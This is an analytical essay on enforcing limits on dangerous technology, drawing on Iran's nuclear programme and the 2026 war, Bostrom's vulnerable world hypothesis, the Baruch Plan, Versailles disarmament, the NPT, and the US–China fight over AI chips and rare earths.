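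On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume. By then Britain, France and Germany had triggered the nuclear deal's snapback mechanism, which restored UN sanctions at the end of that month. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against the country. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), inspectors still got into each undamaged site at least once before the next war, except for a power plant under construction.

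### The war of 2026 and the Strait of Hormuz

On 26 February 2026 a third round of talks in Geneva ended without a deal. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again, and the first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. The strikes damaged a heavy-water plant at Khondab and the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz. One attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr.

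This time Iran retaliated far more widely. The Gulf states counted more than 7,000 missiles and drones aimed at them during the war. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes. Reuters' *What issues do the US and Iran need to resolve* (2026) called the result an unprecedented oil supply shock.

The difference between Iran's two responses fits the enforcement inequality, in which an attack is worthwhile only if its expected gain exceeds its own cost plus the likely harm from retaliation. In 2025 the United States struck three sites and stopped, and Iran's leaders had reason to hold back because a wider war could have ended their rule. In 2026 the attackers killed the head of state on the first day. His successors had less reason to hold back, both because of that killing and because restraint in 2025 had not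 prevented a second attack.

Iranian officials had threatened for decades to close the strait, but the threat did not prevent the attack. Closing it made the next threat much more believable. By November, President Trump had held off on bombing Iran again because he had concluded that it would not change the outcome and might bring reprisals against Gulf energy plants, according to Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026). The Gulf states had also pressed him not to attack. Iran had therefore deterred a second campaign mainly by threatening third countries, much as North Korea protected itself in 1994 by threatening Seoul.

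The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April, but direct talks in Islamabad that month failed. The United States then began blockading Iranian ports. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum meant to lead to a permanent settlement. The final agreement would settle what to do with the enriched uranium, and one option was to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. The United States suspended the blockade for about a month.

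Within two weeks the negotiators were again arguing about the strait. Iran had first closed it in retaliation. Now Iran wanted recognition of its control and planned to charge ships a toll from mid-August, according to *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (The Straits Times, 2026). On 8 July Trump declared the memorandum over, and the blockade resumed.

In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Low-level fighting continued. On 17 November American aircraft hit a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island, and Iran launched drones towards Bahrain (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026).

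On 1 December Trump said he was not seeking an agreement "in any way, shape, or form" (Xinhua, *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*, 2026). Qatar, one of the mediators, said the same day that contacts were continuing. On 6 December, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said Washington had not answered his government's ceasefire plan.

### Each side bets on time

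In Fearon's waiting contest, the state that loses less from having no deal has the stronger bargaining position. Washington and Tehran each seem to think they lose less.

AFP's *'Break the blockade'* reports that Iran's consumer prices in the month to 21 November were 85.8% higher than a year earlier, and that its currency fell to a record low of three million rials to the dollar. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, has described sustained economic pressure as a third option between renewed war and a weak deal. But the war is unpopular in the United States, and Trump's party lost control of Congress in the November elections. One analyst told AFP that Iran would probably wait until January to see whether the new Congress cut off money for the war.

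In Fearon's model, states can only wait, but Iran and the United States can also change each other's costs. American warships have been escorting tankers through the strait, which is still dangerous but no longer completely closed. Gulf producers exported about 13 million barrels of oil a day in November, roughly 80% of the pre-war level, and about two-thirds of it went through Hormuz in these convoys, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy says that only five or six ships a day get through, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war. The two figures are closer than they seem, because a day's exports through the strait would fill only four or five of the largest tankers.

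The convoys weaken Iran's position because its opponents can wait longer when more oil reaches the market. On 1 December Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the parliamentary speaker and chief negotiator, threatened to stop all Gulf oil exports by ship or pipeline. He said Iran would make the blockade's cost "so high that continuing it no longer benefits them." Alan Eyre, a former American negotiator, expects Iran to escalate if the blockade stays, because Iran cannot hold out otherwise. If he is right, the contest may end in more fighting instead of a concession.

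### Who gives up what first

Iran has offered to reopen the strait within two days if the United States lifts the blockade and oil sanctions, releases frozen assets and ends the war on all fronts. It would discuss its nuclear programme later, but the United States wants verifiable nuclear commitments from the start.

The order matters because some concessions are easier to take back than others. Iran could mine the strait again and the United States could resume its blockade, so each could punish the other for cheating on that exchange. Iran could not easily replace uranium it had shipped abroad or diluted, since it has lost most of the plants it would need to enrich more. It would therefore have to trust a promise of relief if it gave up the uranium first, but Washington would lose its best means of getting the uranium if it ended the blockade first.

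Suppose relief from sanctions and blockade is worth 1 unit a month to Iran, and keeping the uranium is worth 20 units in total. The relief would then have to last 20 months to justify giving up the uranium. Under the 2015 deal, it lasted about 28 months. The June memorandum collapsed after three weeks, and the pause in the blockade lasted about a month. If war resumed after two months, the relief would have to be worth 10 units a month.

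In September negotiators explored a phased arrangement, and sources told Reuters that the challenge was to make concessions durable enough for both sides to trust, according to MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026). European officials have suggested that each side make its concessions to third parties, chiefly the Gulf states. Compellence is hard partly because the target has to give way in public, and Iran's government could present such terms as a regional settlement. It would still face Revolutionary Guards officers who think they have won and politicians who fear looking soft.

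### The missing uranium

The last reliable figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% is 440.9 kg, and it is almost 18 months old. The IAEA verified 432.9 kg of this and estimated the rest from operating records. In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency concluded that it could not confirm the stock's current size or location, or whether Iran was still enriching uranium. News reports that Iran "has" 440 kg repeat the old estimate.

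Two accounts of its location compete.

| Place | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnels at Isfahan | Iran stored 60% uranium there before the 2025 strikes. Bombs hit an entrance but seem to have left the store largely unharmed | Satellite images in early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance, so Iran may have moved some |
| Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified complex near Natanz | European and other Western officials cite intelligence that a "significant portion" is probably there | The officials spoke anonymously, and no inspector has confirmed it |

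Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) reported on 6 November that most of the stock was believed to be still at Isfahan. Reuters' account of Pickaxe Mountain, which Khaleej Times carried, appeared eleven days later. Both could be true if Iran split the stock. Iran told the IAEA as the first bombs fell that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, but it has never explained them.

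The location matters because Iran could finish the work with few machines. A few hundred advanced centrifuges could enrich enough 60% uranium for one bomb within weeks, so even after the destruction of 22,000, a small number could be enough if they survived. Inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges in February 2021, more than four years before the first strikes. The Institute for Science and International Security, in its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025), named Pickaxe Mountain as a possible place to rebuild every stage of the work. Iran would still have to turn the uranium into metal and make a working weapon.

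Since the war began in February 2026, IAEA inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station. Iran told the agency on 3 November that American threats made normal inspections impossible. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador answered that the four countries were blaming the victim of an attack (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

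Coe and Vaynman's trade-off partly supports the ambassador's argument. An inspector who finds surviving uranium also reveals its location to a potential attacker, so a government that only wanted to keep the uranium as a bargaining chip would refuse access too. The refusal alone is therefore weak evidence that Iran is building a bomb.

Iranian lawmakers still talk of leaving the NPT, but Iran would gain little by leaving. It already keeps inspectors out of the sites that matter. Withdrawal would also require three months' notice, and Iran's enemies could use that time to attack.

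### Did force work?

Supporters of the strikes can point to the wrecked enrichment plants. In October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Iran had been making over 30 kg of uranium enriched to 60% each month, and it later declared that it was not enriching at all. It also signed a memorandum in June that provided for disposing of the stock, and the blockade may yet produce a firmer commitment.

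A senior European official, briefed by his country's intelligence agency, told Reuters that the American campaign had "achieved the opposite of what was intended." He thought it had strengthened Iran's hardliners and worsened the nuclear problem. Another said Iran had every reason to pursue a secret programme to deter future attacks. The closest precedent is Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, since Iraq began serious weapons work only after it. But Iran also learned that it could do great harm with missiles and mines, which may make a bomb seem less urgent.

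The strikes could have delayed an Iranian bomb while also making Iran want one more strongly. Suppose that without the strikes Iran had a 5% chance of building a bomb each year, and that the strikes made this impossible for two years but raised the yearly chance to 15% afterwards. The total chance that Iran had built a bomb would then be lower with the strikes for almost three years, and higher from then on. If the later yearly chance rose only to 7%, the total would stay lower for almost seven years. The United States and Israel could bomb again to gain more time, but that would mean another war.

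Several kinds of evidence would help decide how large the two effects are.

| Evidence | Would suggest that force set Iran back | Would suggest that force backfired |
|---|---|---|
| A count of the 60% uranium | All 440.9 kg is where Iran stored it before the strikes, or under rubble | Iran moved some of it and cannot account for it |
| Centrifuges and parts made since 2021 | Few survive, and none are running | Iran has a hidden plant or is assembling one |
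| Records of what Iran's leaders decided | They gave no order to build a bomb | They gave the order after June 2025 or February 2026 |
| The terms of any deal | Iran accepts stricter limits than it offered in Geneva in February 2026 | It accepts only looser limits, or none |

If records showed that Iran had decided to build a bomb before June 2025, they would strengthen the case for the strikes, because the strikes could not have prompted that decision. Any such records may stay secret for decades. Inspectors could count the uranium and look for centrifuges much sooner. Grossi has proposed reviving the Cairo agreement so that they can return gradually, but Iran says it will not let them into the damaged sites until the war has ended for good.

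## How much power an enforcer needs

American and Israeli bombs wrecked Iran's enrichment plants, but neither government has been able to make Iran account for its uranium. Perhaps some restrictions need a much stronger enforcer. *Preponderance* is a lead in power large enough for an enforcer to impose a restriction with losses and expense it will accept. Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case for wanting such an enforcer in his vulnerable world hypothesis, although he does not recommend creating one.

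### The vulnerable world argument

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one by luck. An atomic bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one, governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and somebody would have used it.

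Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing acts that nearly everyone condemns, or reliably get states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

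| Danger | Who causes it | Bostrom's imagined example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | A few individuals | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Very effective policing in every country |
| Mass destruction becomes attractive | A few powerful states | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Effective global governance |
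| Small harms add up | Millions of people acting normally | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Effective global governance |
| Hidden accident | Nobody on purpose | An experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, and luck |

Bostrom argues that milder remedies would give only partial protection. Halting all research is unrealistic, and scientists would rediscover whatever a government kept secret. Reducing the number of people who want mass destruction would help little if one were enough to cause it, and he estimates that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Policing alone would not be enough, since a government might refuse to police its own citizens or might itself be the danger. He concludes that only very effective policing and strong global governance together would protect against most such technologies.

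Bostrom argues that strong global governance could come from an international institution or, in theory, from one superpower dominant enough "unilaterally to impose a stabilization scheme on the rest of the world" in an emergency. His argument makes a dominant power necessary only if we also assume that rival states will never build a strong enough institution together.

| Premise | Reason to accept it | Reason to doubt it |
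|---|---|---|
| Invention will eventually produce a black ball | Nothing guaranteed that atomic bombs would be hard to make | Nobody has found one, and defences may keep pace |
| States may refuse even vital agreements | The Cold War rivals both feared nuclear war but disarmed only in part | Nearly every state agreed to protect the ozone layer |
| Agreement may come too late | Talks can take decades, while a dangerous discovery could spread in days | Early controls on laboratories and equipment could buy time |
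| Partial measures are not enough | With some technologies, a single refusal could be fatal | Most known dangers are not like this |
| Only a dominant power can close the gap | States have never created a world body able to overrule a great power | Rivals have sometimes enforced a restriction jointly |

The premise that some states will refuse agreements others consider vital is well supported, since India, Iran and North Korea have all done so. Bostrom leaves open whether a black ball exists, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that none does. The claim that only a dominant power could provide protection is the most doubtful. The record of past enforcers also shows that a large lead in power is harder to use than it looks.

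### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and in 1946 it proposed a worldwide ban. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, drafted the scheme with advice from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from the mines onwards. Any country with its own uranium plant would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for.

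The financier Bernard Baruch added terms on punishment to the plan and presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, a collection of reporting from that year, records his demand for "swift and sure punishment by banning any veto to protect a willful violator". Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a rival proposal five days later.

| Issue | American plan | Soviet plan |
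|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Controls first, in stages, after which the United States would give up its bombs | A ban first, with all bombs destroyed within three months |
| Who controls atomic work | A new international authority | National governments, with international inspection added to the proposals in late 1946 |
| Who punishes violators | UN members, with no veto | National courts and the Security Council, with the veto intact |

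Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs. Most UN members sided with Washington, so without a veto the Soviet Union could not have stopped a majority from lawfully voting for war against it. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, called the plan a device for keeping the American monopoly. Stalin, who had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, probably would not have accepted any version. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, he approved the offer of inspections in November 1946, after the Americans had attacked Soviet proposals for lacking any international control. Decades later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

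In December ten of the commission's 12 members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, including mutual distrust and clashing interests around the world. They add that by mid-1946 American officials had given up whatever hope they had in international control.

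The dispute over the veto was less important than it seemed. The Americans argued that controls would be useless if a violator could block enforcement, according to a July 1946 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. But Time's *The Inflexibles* pointed out that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too. Punishing a great power would have meant war, whatever the voting rules. The plan therefore depended on whether the United States could win such a war with losses it would accept.

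The US nuclear arsenal was small in the late 1940s. According to figures the government later released, it had 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. Crews stored the bombs in pieces, and a team of about 40 men needed two days to assemble one. For much of this time, only about 30 bombers could carry them.

Some Americans still wanted to use the atomic monopoly before it ended. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally. Gentile, a historian of air power, finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread, though leaders often spoke of it cryptically because striking first went against an American ideal. The debate became more public after the first Soviet test in August 1949. According to Time's *Background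 For War* (1950), the case for war was that American superiority would never be greater, and that a couple of hundred Soviet bombs could destroy American industry. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called for a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned his speech, and the air force suspended a general who said he could destroy the Soviet bomb plants in a week.

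President Truman had practical as well as moral reasons to reject preventive war. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but that the Soviet Union would not surrender and its army could still overrun much of Western Europe. American intelligence did not know where all the Soviet bomb plants were, and it thought there was plenty of time. As late as July 1949, the CIA put the most likely date of the first Soviet test in mid-1953.

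*NSC 68*, the National Security Council's strategy review of April 1950, judged that the atomic force could "open the road to victory in a long war" but could not by itself improve the American position in the Cold War. It also judged that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable. In terms of the enforcement inequality, a strike was too unlikely to end the Soviet programme and would have brought too much harm in return. Meanwhile, the American monopoly gave Stalin a strong reason to build a bomb quickly.

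### Germany after 1919

The Allies had a much greater advantage over Germany after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 volunteers, abolished conscription and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. In *From Versailles to Baghdad*, a study of how victors have limited the arms of defeated states, Tanner (1992) argues that disarming Germany had not been an Allied war aim and owed more to British electoral politics. From the start, therefore, the Allies did not all value this demand equally.

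After the First World War, the Allies gave their inspectors in Germany broad powers. The U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, an annotated text of the Treaty of Versailles, explains that the military commission chose where Germany had to deliver its weapons and supervised their destruction. Germany had to hand over any documents the commission considered necessary and pay its expenses. Allied troops also occupied the Rhineland, Germany's western borderland. In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, unless Germany disarmed and accepted their bill for war damage. A new German government accepted these terms within a week. By the end of 1922 the inspectors had supervised the destruction of most of the heavy weapons.

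In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr because Germany had missed reparations deliveries of coal and timber. Britain refused to take part. German workers and officials stopped cooperating, and their government printed money to support them, which turned severe inflation into a collapse of the currency. Germany gave up its resistance in September, but the occupation also weakened the franc and left France in need of British and American help. The settlement of 1924 reduced Germany's yearly payments and made it harder for France to impose penalties alone. The last French troops left the Ruhr in August 1925.

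Germany also obstructed the inspectors during the Ruhr crisis, and they could not make another general inspection until late 1924. In a report summarised in the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925), they accused the Germans of resistance, secret military training for young people and hiding surplus weapons. The Allies had postponed their withdrawal from the area around Cologne because of such violations, but left by the end of January 1926 after Germany promised to correct some of them.

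Inspectors in Germany could not see what the army was doing abroad. In the Soviet Union, German officers trained pilots at Lipetsk from 1925 and later opened a tank school. A Dutch company under German control designed submarines. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* exposed the cooperation with the Soviet army, and the German politician Philipp Scheidemann denounced it in parliament. The Allies nevertheless agreed that month to withdraw the inspectors, who left on 31 January 1927.

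Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the former Allied commander, announced that Germany had met its obligations. Time's *Momentous Transition* said that Foch knew better than anyone that this was untrue, but that Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe, so the Allies might as well accept his statement. Accepting it was reasonable in the short run, because Germany still had a small army and no real air force when Hitler took power in January 1933. Its cheating had preserved skills and designs more than it had built up forces.

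Those skills helped Hitler rearm quickly once nobody was enforcing the limits. He announced conscription in March 1935. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35% the size of Britain's, far more than the treaty allowed. In March 1936, German troops marched into the Rhineland, which Allied soldiers had left in 1930. France had a much stronger army but would not act without British support. By the time Britain and France declared war in 1939, Germany was strong enough to defeat France.

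Tanner concludes that controlling German arms divided the Allies and destabilised the postwar order, and he thinks coercion prevents such arrangements from becoming lasting agreements. After the Second World War the victors occupied all of Germany and disbanded its armed forces. Western governments later let West Germany rearm within an alliance that protected it, but under limits that ended only in 1986. The limits may have lasted because West Germany had something to gain from accepting them.

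### Two rivals enforcing one treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union could not dominate each other, but together they were far more powerful than almost every other state. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines two views of the NPT: that it is a grand bargain most states accept because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers, and that it is a cartel of strong states that coerces the weak. In its model, most states comply willingly, which makes it practical for the superpowers to coerce the few that will not.

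The superpowers must punish a state together, because a state that only one of them punishes can turn to the other. Suppose a government values a bomb at 40 and a superpower's aid and protection at 60. If its patron abandons it and the rival superpower offers support worth 50, the government loses only 10 in support, which is less than the bomb is worth to it, so it builds the bomb. If neither superpower will help, it would lose 60, so it gives up the bomb. Joint enforcement also reassures each superpower that the other will not gain allies by being lenient.

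The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and took back used fuel from the power reactors it sold to its allies. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, which confirmed the finding, and pressure from both and from several European governments led South Africa to abandon the site. Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argues that the United States has worked to stop or slow the spread of nuclear weapons since the start of the nuclear age, through treaties, alliances, sanctions and threats of attack. He argues that it did this to friends as well as enemies because it wanted both safety and freedom to act.

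Scholars disagree about why the superpowers cooperated on non-proliferation. Coe and Vaynman point to the trouble China and France caused their allies after getting the bomb. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews, the historian Leopoldo Nuti replies that Moscow worried mainly about West Germany. He also thinks Washington became keener on non-proliferation once Soviet missiles could hit American cities. If he is right, the two states cooperated more because they feared each other than because they were strong.

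Both superpowers made exceptions when they needed a country's help. Nuti writes that "the overall strategic priority clearly trumped the non-proliferation one". The United States sometimes settled for pressing Israel, South Africa and Pakistan to keep their weapons hidden and untested. *Durable Institution Under Fire*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that more than 30 states have explored getting nuclear weapons and nine now have them, but says the NPT's success may be a product of the Cold War. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) finds that growing rivalry is eroding the cooperation that supported it.

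### Why more power can backfire

Power raises the chance that force will work and reduces the harm that retaliation can do. But, as in Pauly's assurance dilemma, it also makes the enforcer's promises of safety harder to believe. A simple model shows how these effects compete. Let p be the chance that an enforcer punishes a state that defies it, f the chance that it attacks the state even if it complies, L the state's loss in either case, and B the value of the technology to it. The state does better to comply if

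(p − f)L > (1 − p)B

In this illustration L is 100 and B is 60.

| Enforcer | p | f | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate power, trusted | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 | 30 | Complies |
| Great power, distrusted | 0.8 | 0.7 | 10 | 12 | Refuses |
| Great power, trusted | 0.8 | 0.1 | 70 | 12 | Complies |
| Great power, unwilling to act | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 48 | Refuses |

A trusted enforcer of moderate strength can therefore succeed where a stronger but distrusted one fails. Iraq after 1991 resembles the case of the distrusted enforcer, because Saddam expected similar penalties whether he complied or refused. Germany in 1936 resembles the case of the unwilling enforcer. Fear can also raise B, because a frightened state has more use for a weapon. If B rose from 60 to 90, the state facing the moderate, trusted enforcer would refuse too.

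An enforcer's lead in power also has to last as long as the restriction. A state that expects the enforcer to weaken can comply for now, keep its engineers and wait, as German officers did in the 1920s. In *The End of Inhibition?*, Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that American success against proliferation depended on power, agreement between Republicans and Democrats, and other states' belief that American leadership was legitimate. They argue that all three are now weaker. By one measure of resources for war, the American share of the world total fell from 15% in 1989 to 13% in 2016, while China's rose from 11% to 23%.

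Targets can now turn to more suppliers and buyers. Of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, the United States supplied four, while China and Russia supplied 19. Vietnam, which had other sellers, gave Washington only a non-binding statement in 2014 that it would forgo enrichment. Iran sold more oil to China in 2022 than in 2017, before American sanctions returned. Anderson and colleagues note that an enforcer must be strong relative to other great powers as well as its target. No state has had preponderance over a major nuclear-armed rival, though some people expect AI to provide it.

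### Two bans without a dominant enforcer

Nearly 190 states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and 193 have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. No single power imposed either treaty. The biological one dates from a time when the Soviet Union was roughly the military equal of the United States, and the United States had to be persuaded to ratify the chemical one. By July 2023, members of the chemical treaty had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes.

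Low military value explains much of this. President Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers thought germs were slow and unreliable in battle, and that nuclear weapons already deterred attack. They also had reason to discourage a cheap weapon that smaller states could copy. Gas had a similar problem, since soldiers with masks and protective suits could fight through it. The taboo also discouraged governments, most of which did not want other states to associate them with weapons people found repellent.

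Some governments joined these treaties and violated them. The secret Soviet germ weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and no government punished the Soviet Union for it. International investigators found Syria's air force responsible for gas attacks after Syria had joined the chemical treaty. The two treaties show that a nearly universal ban can succeed without a dominant enforcer when most governments have little use for the weapon. They are weaker evidence about Bostrom's hardest case, because the world could survive the violations that occurred. If a technology could kill billions, a single hidden programme might be disastrous.

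### The danger of a dominant enforcer

An enforcer strong enough to impose any restriction could also use that power for other ends. Bostrom notes, for example, that better surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion or let an intolerant majority persecute people with unpopular beliefs. A world government based on a harmful ideology or controlled by a narrow interest group might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system. He offers no overall verdict, and says that his hypothesis is only one consideration in favour of stronger policing and global governance.

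Whether a dominant power is worth creating depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is. If the technology has a 0.1% yearly chance of devastating civilisation, the chance of disaster over a century is about 10%. Creating a power that removes this risk is a mistake if the power is more likely than that to become a lasting tyranny, and the two outcomes are equally bad. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1%, the risk over a century is 63%, and a much larger risk of tyranny might be worth taking. Nobody knows the chance of disaster or of tyranny with any confidence.

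Bostrom also argues that waiting for clear evidence may be dangerous, because a government could not build a reliable surveillance system within days of a discovery. But building the system in advance creates some of its danger immediately. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the system.

Shared control makes both abuse and justified enforcement less likely. If two parties decide independently, and each has a 20% chance of approving an abuse and a 90% chance of approving justified enforcement, the chance that both approve is 4% for the abuse and 81% for the justified enforcement. With five parties, the figures are about 0.03% and 59%. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over this tradeoff in 1946. The United States expected to be the enforcer and wanted no vetoes, while the Soviet Union expected to be the target and insisted on keeping its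 veto.

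## Resistance to limits on AI chips and autonomous weapons

The United States cannot dictate how China develops AI, but American companies design most of the chips that train AI models. Nvidia has nearly two-thirds of the world market and Google a quarter, according to Epoch AI figures in HeadTopics' *Trump Orders Nvidia Board to Reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO*. Since October 2022 the American government has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China. Like the nuclear suppliers' rules, these controls do not need the buyer's consent, so China has had to make them harmful to American interests or find ways around them. At the United Nations, by contrast, states that oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons can block them just by withholding their agreement.

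### What the chip controls restrict

The first American rules limited chip performance, and chip designers responded with products that fell just below the limits. Washington tightened the rules a year later and extended them to overseas companies with headquarters in China, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Chinese companies that could not buy American chips could still rent computing time on them from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes.

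On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a company from China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It applies to the combined power of linked data centres, and it covers subsidiaries of companies from those countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one.

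These controls serve competition as well as safety. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that a smaller American lead would let China threaten the United States with its own AI and would send more of the profits to Chinese companies. The chip controls also don't limit American laboratories, as a rule concerned only with dangerous AI would. Nor has Washington treated every sale as a danger, since it approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

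China's foreign ministry calls the controls economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington applies its own law to companies in other countries. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a spokesman accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese industry. The objection about jurisdiction has some force, since the new rule governs what a Malaysian data centre may rent to a Chinese customer, but China wrote a similar rule in October 2025.

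### Rare earths

Several rare earth metals go into strong magnets for motors and electronics, and China refined 91% of the world's supply of these metals in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). China also makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in semiconductors. It has controlled exports of gallium and some other materials since 2023, and went much further from the end of 2024 as Washington tightened its own controls.

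| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Widens its chip controls | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs and blocks sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Controls exports of seven rare earths |
| July 2025 | Agrees to allow the H20 again | Agrees to ship more rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Extends its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by a listed firm | Extends its controls to products that contain Chinese rare earths |
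| November 2025 | Suspends the blacklist extension and cuts tariffs | Suspends the October rules and the December 2024 ban |
| November 2026 | Restricts the rental of chips abroad | Threatens countermeasures but prolongs both suspensions |

China's October 2025 rules would have required Beijing's permission for any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Magnet shortages had already threatened to halt production of cars, consumer goods and robots that year, according to NDTV Profit's *China, US Still To Agree On Rare Earth Deal Weeks After Talks*. Weapons and AI chips need rare earths too. President Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software to China.

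On 30 October Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea. The United States dropped its threatened tariff, halved an existing one from 20% to 10%, and suspended the extension of its blacklist. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says the United States suspended the extension in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth rules. Washington had therefore traded away a security measure to keep its factories supplied. China kept its controls from April 2025, which Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) took as a sign that China meant to keep a bargaining chip.

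The United States and China have renewed their truce, but only for two months, to 10 January 2027. China also extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January, but its ban on sales to the American military remains (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). American officials complain that China has not fully kept its promises on minerals. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

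China used rare earths mainly for deterrence. This was not extractive bargaining, because China never offered to limit its AI. It resumed selling minerals in return for relief from tariffs and the blacklist. Its December 2024 export ban failed to prevent further American controls. Its stricter rules of October 2025 made Washington withdraw a control, which is compellence. They also made American officials more cautious, because fear of losing rare earths became an argument against tougher chip rules, though it did not prevent the rental rule of November 2026.

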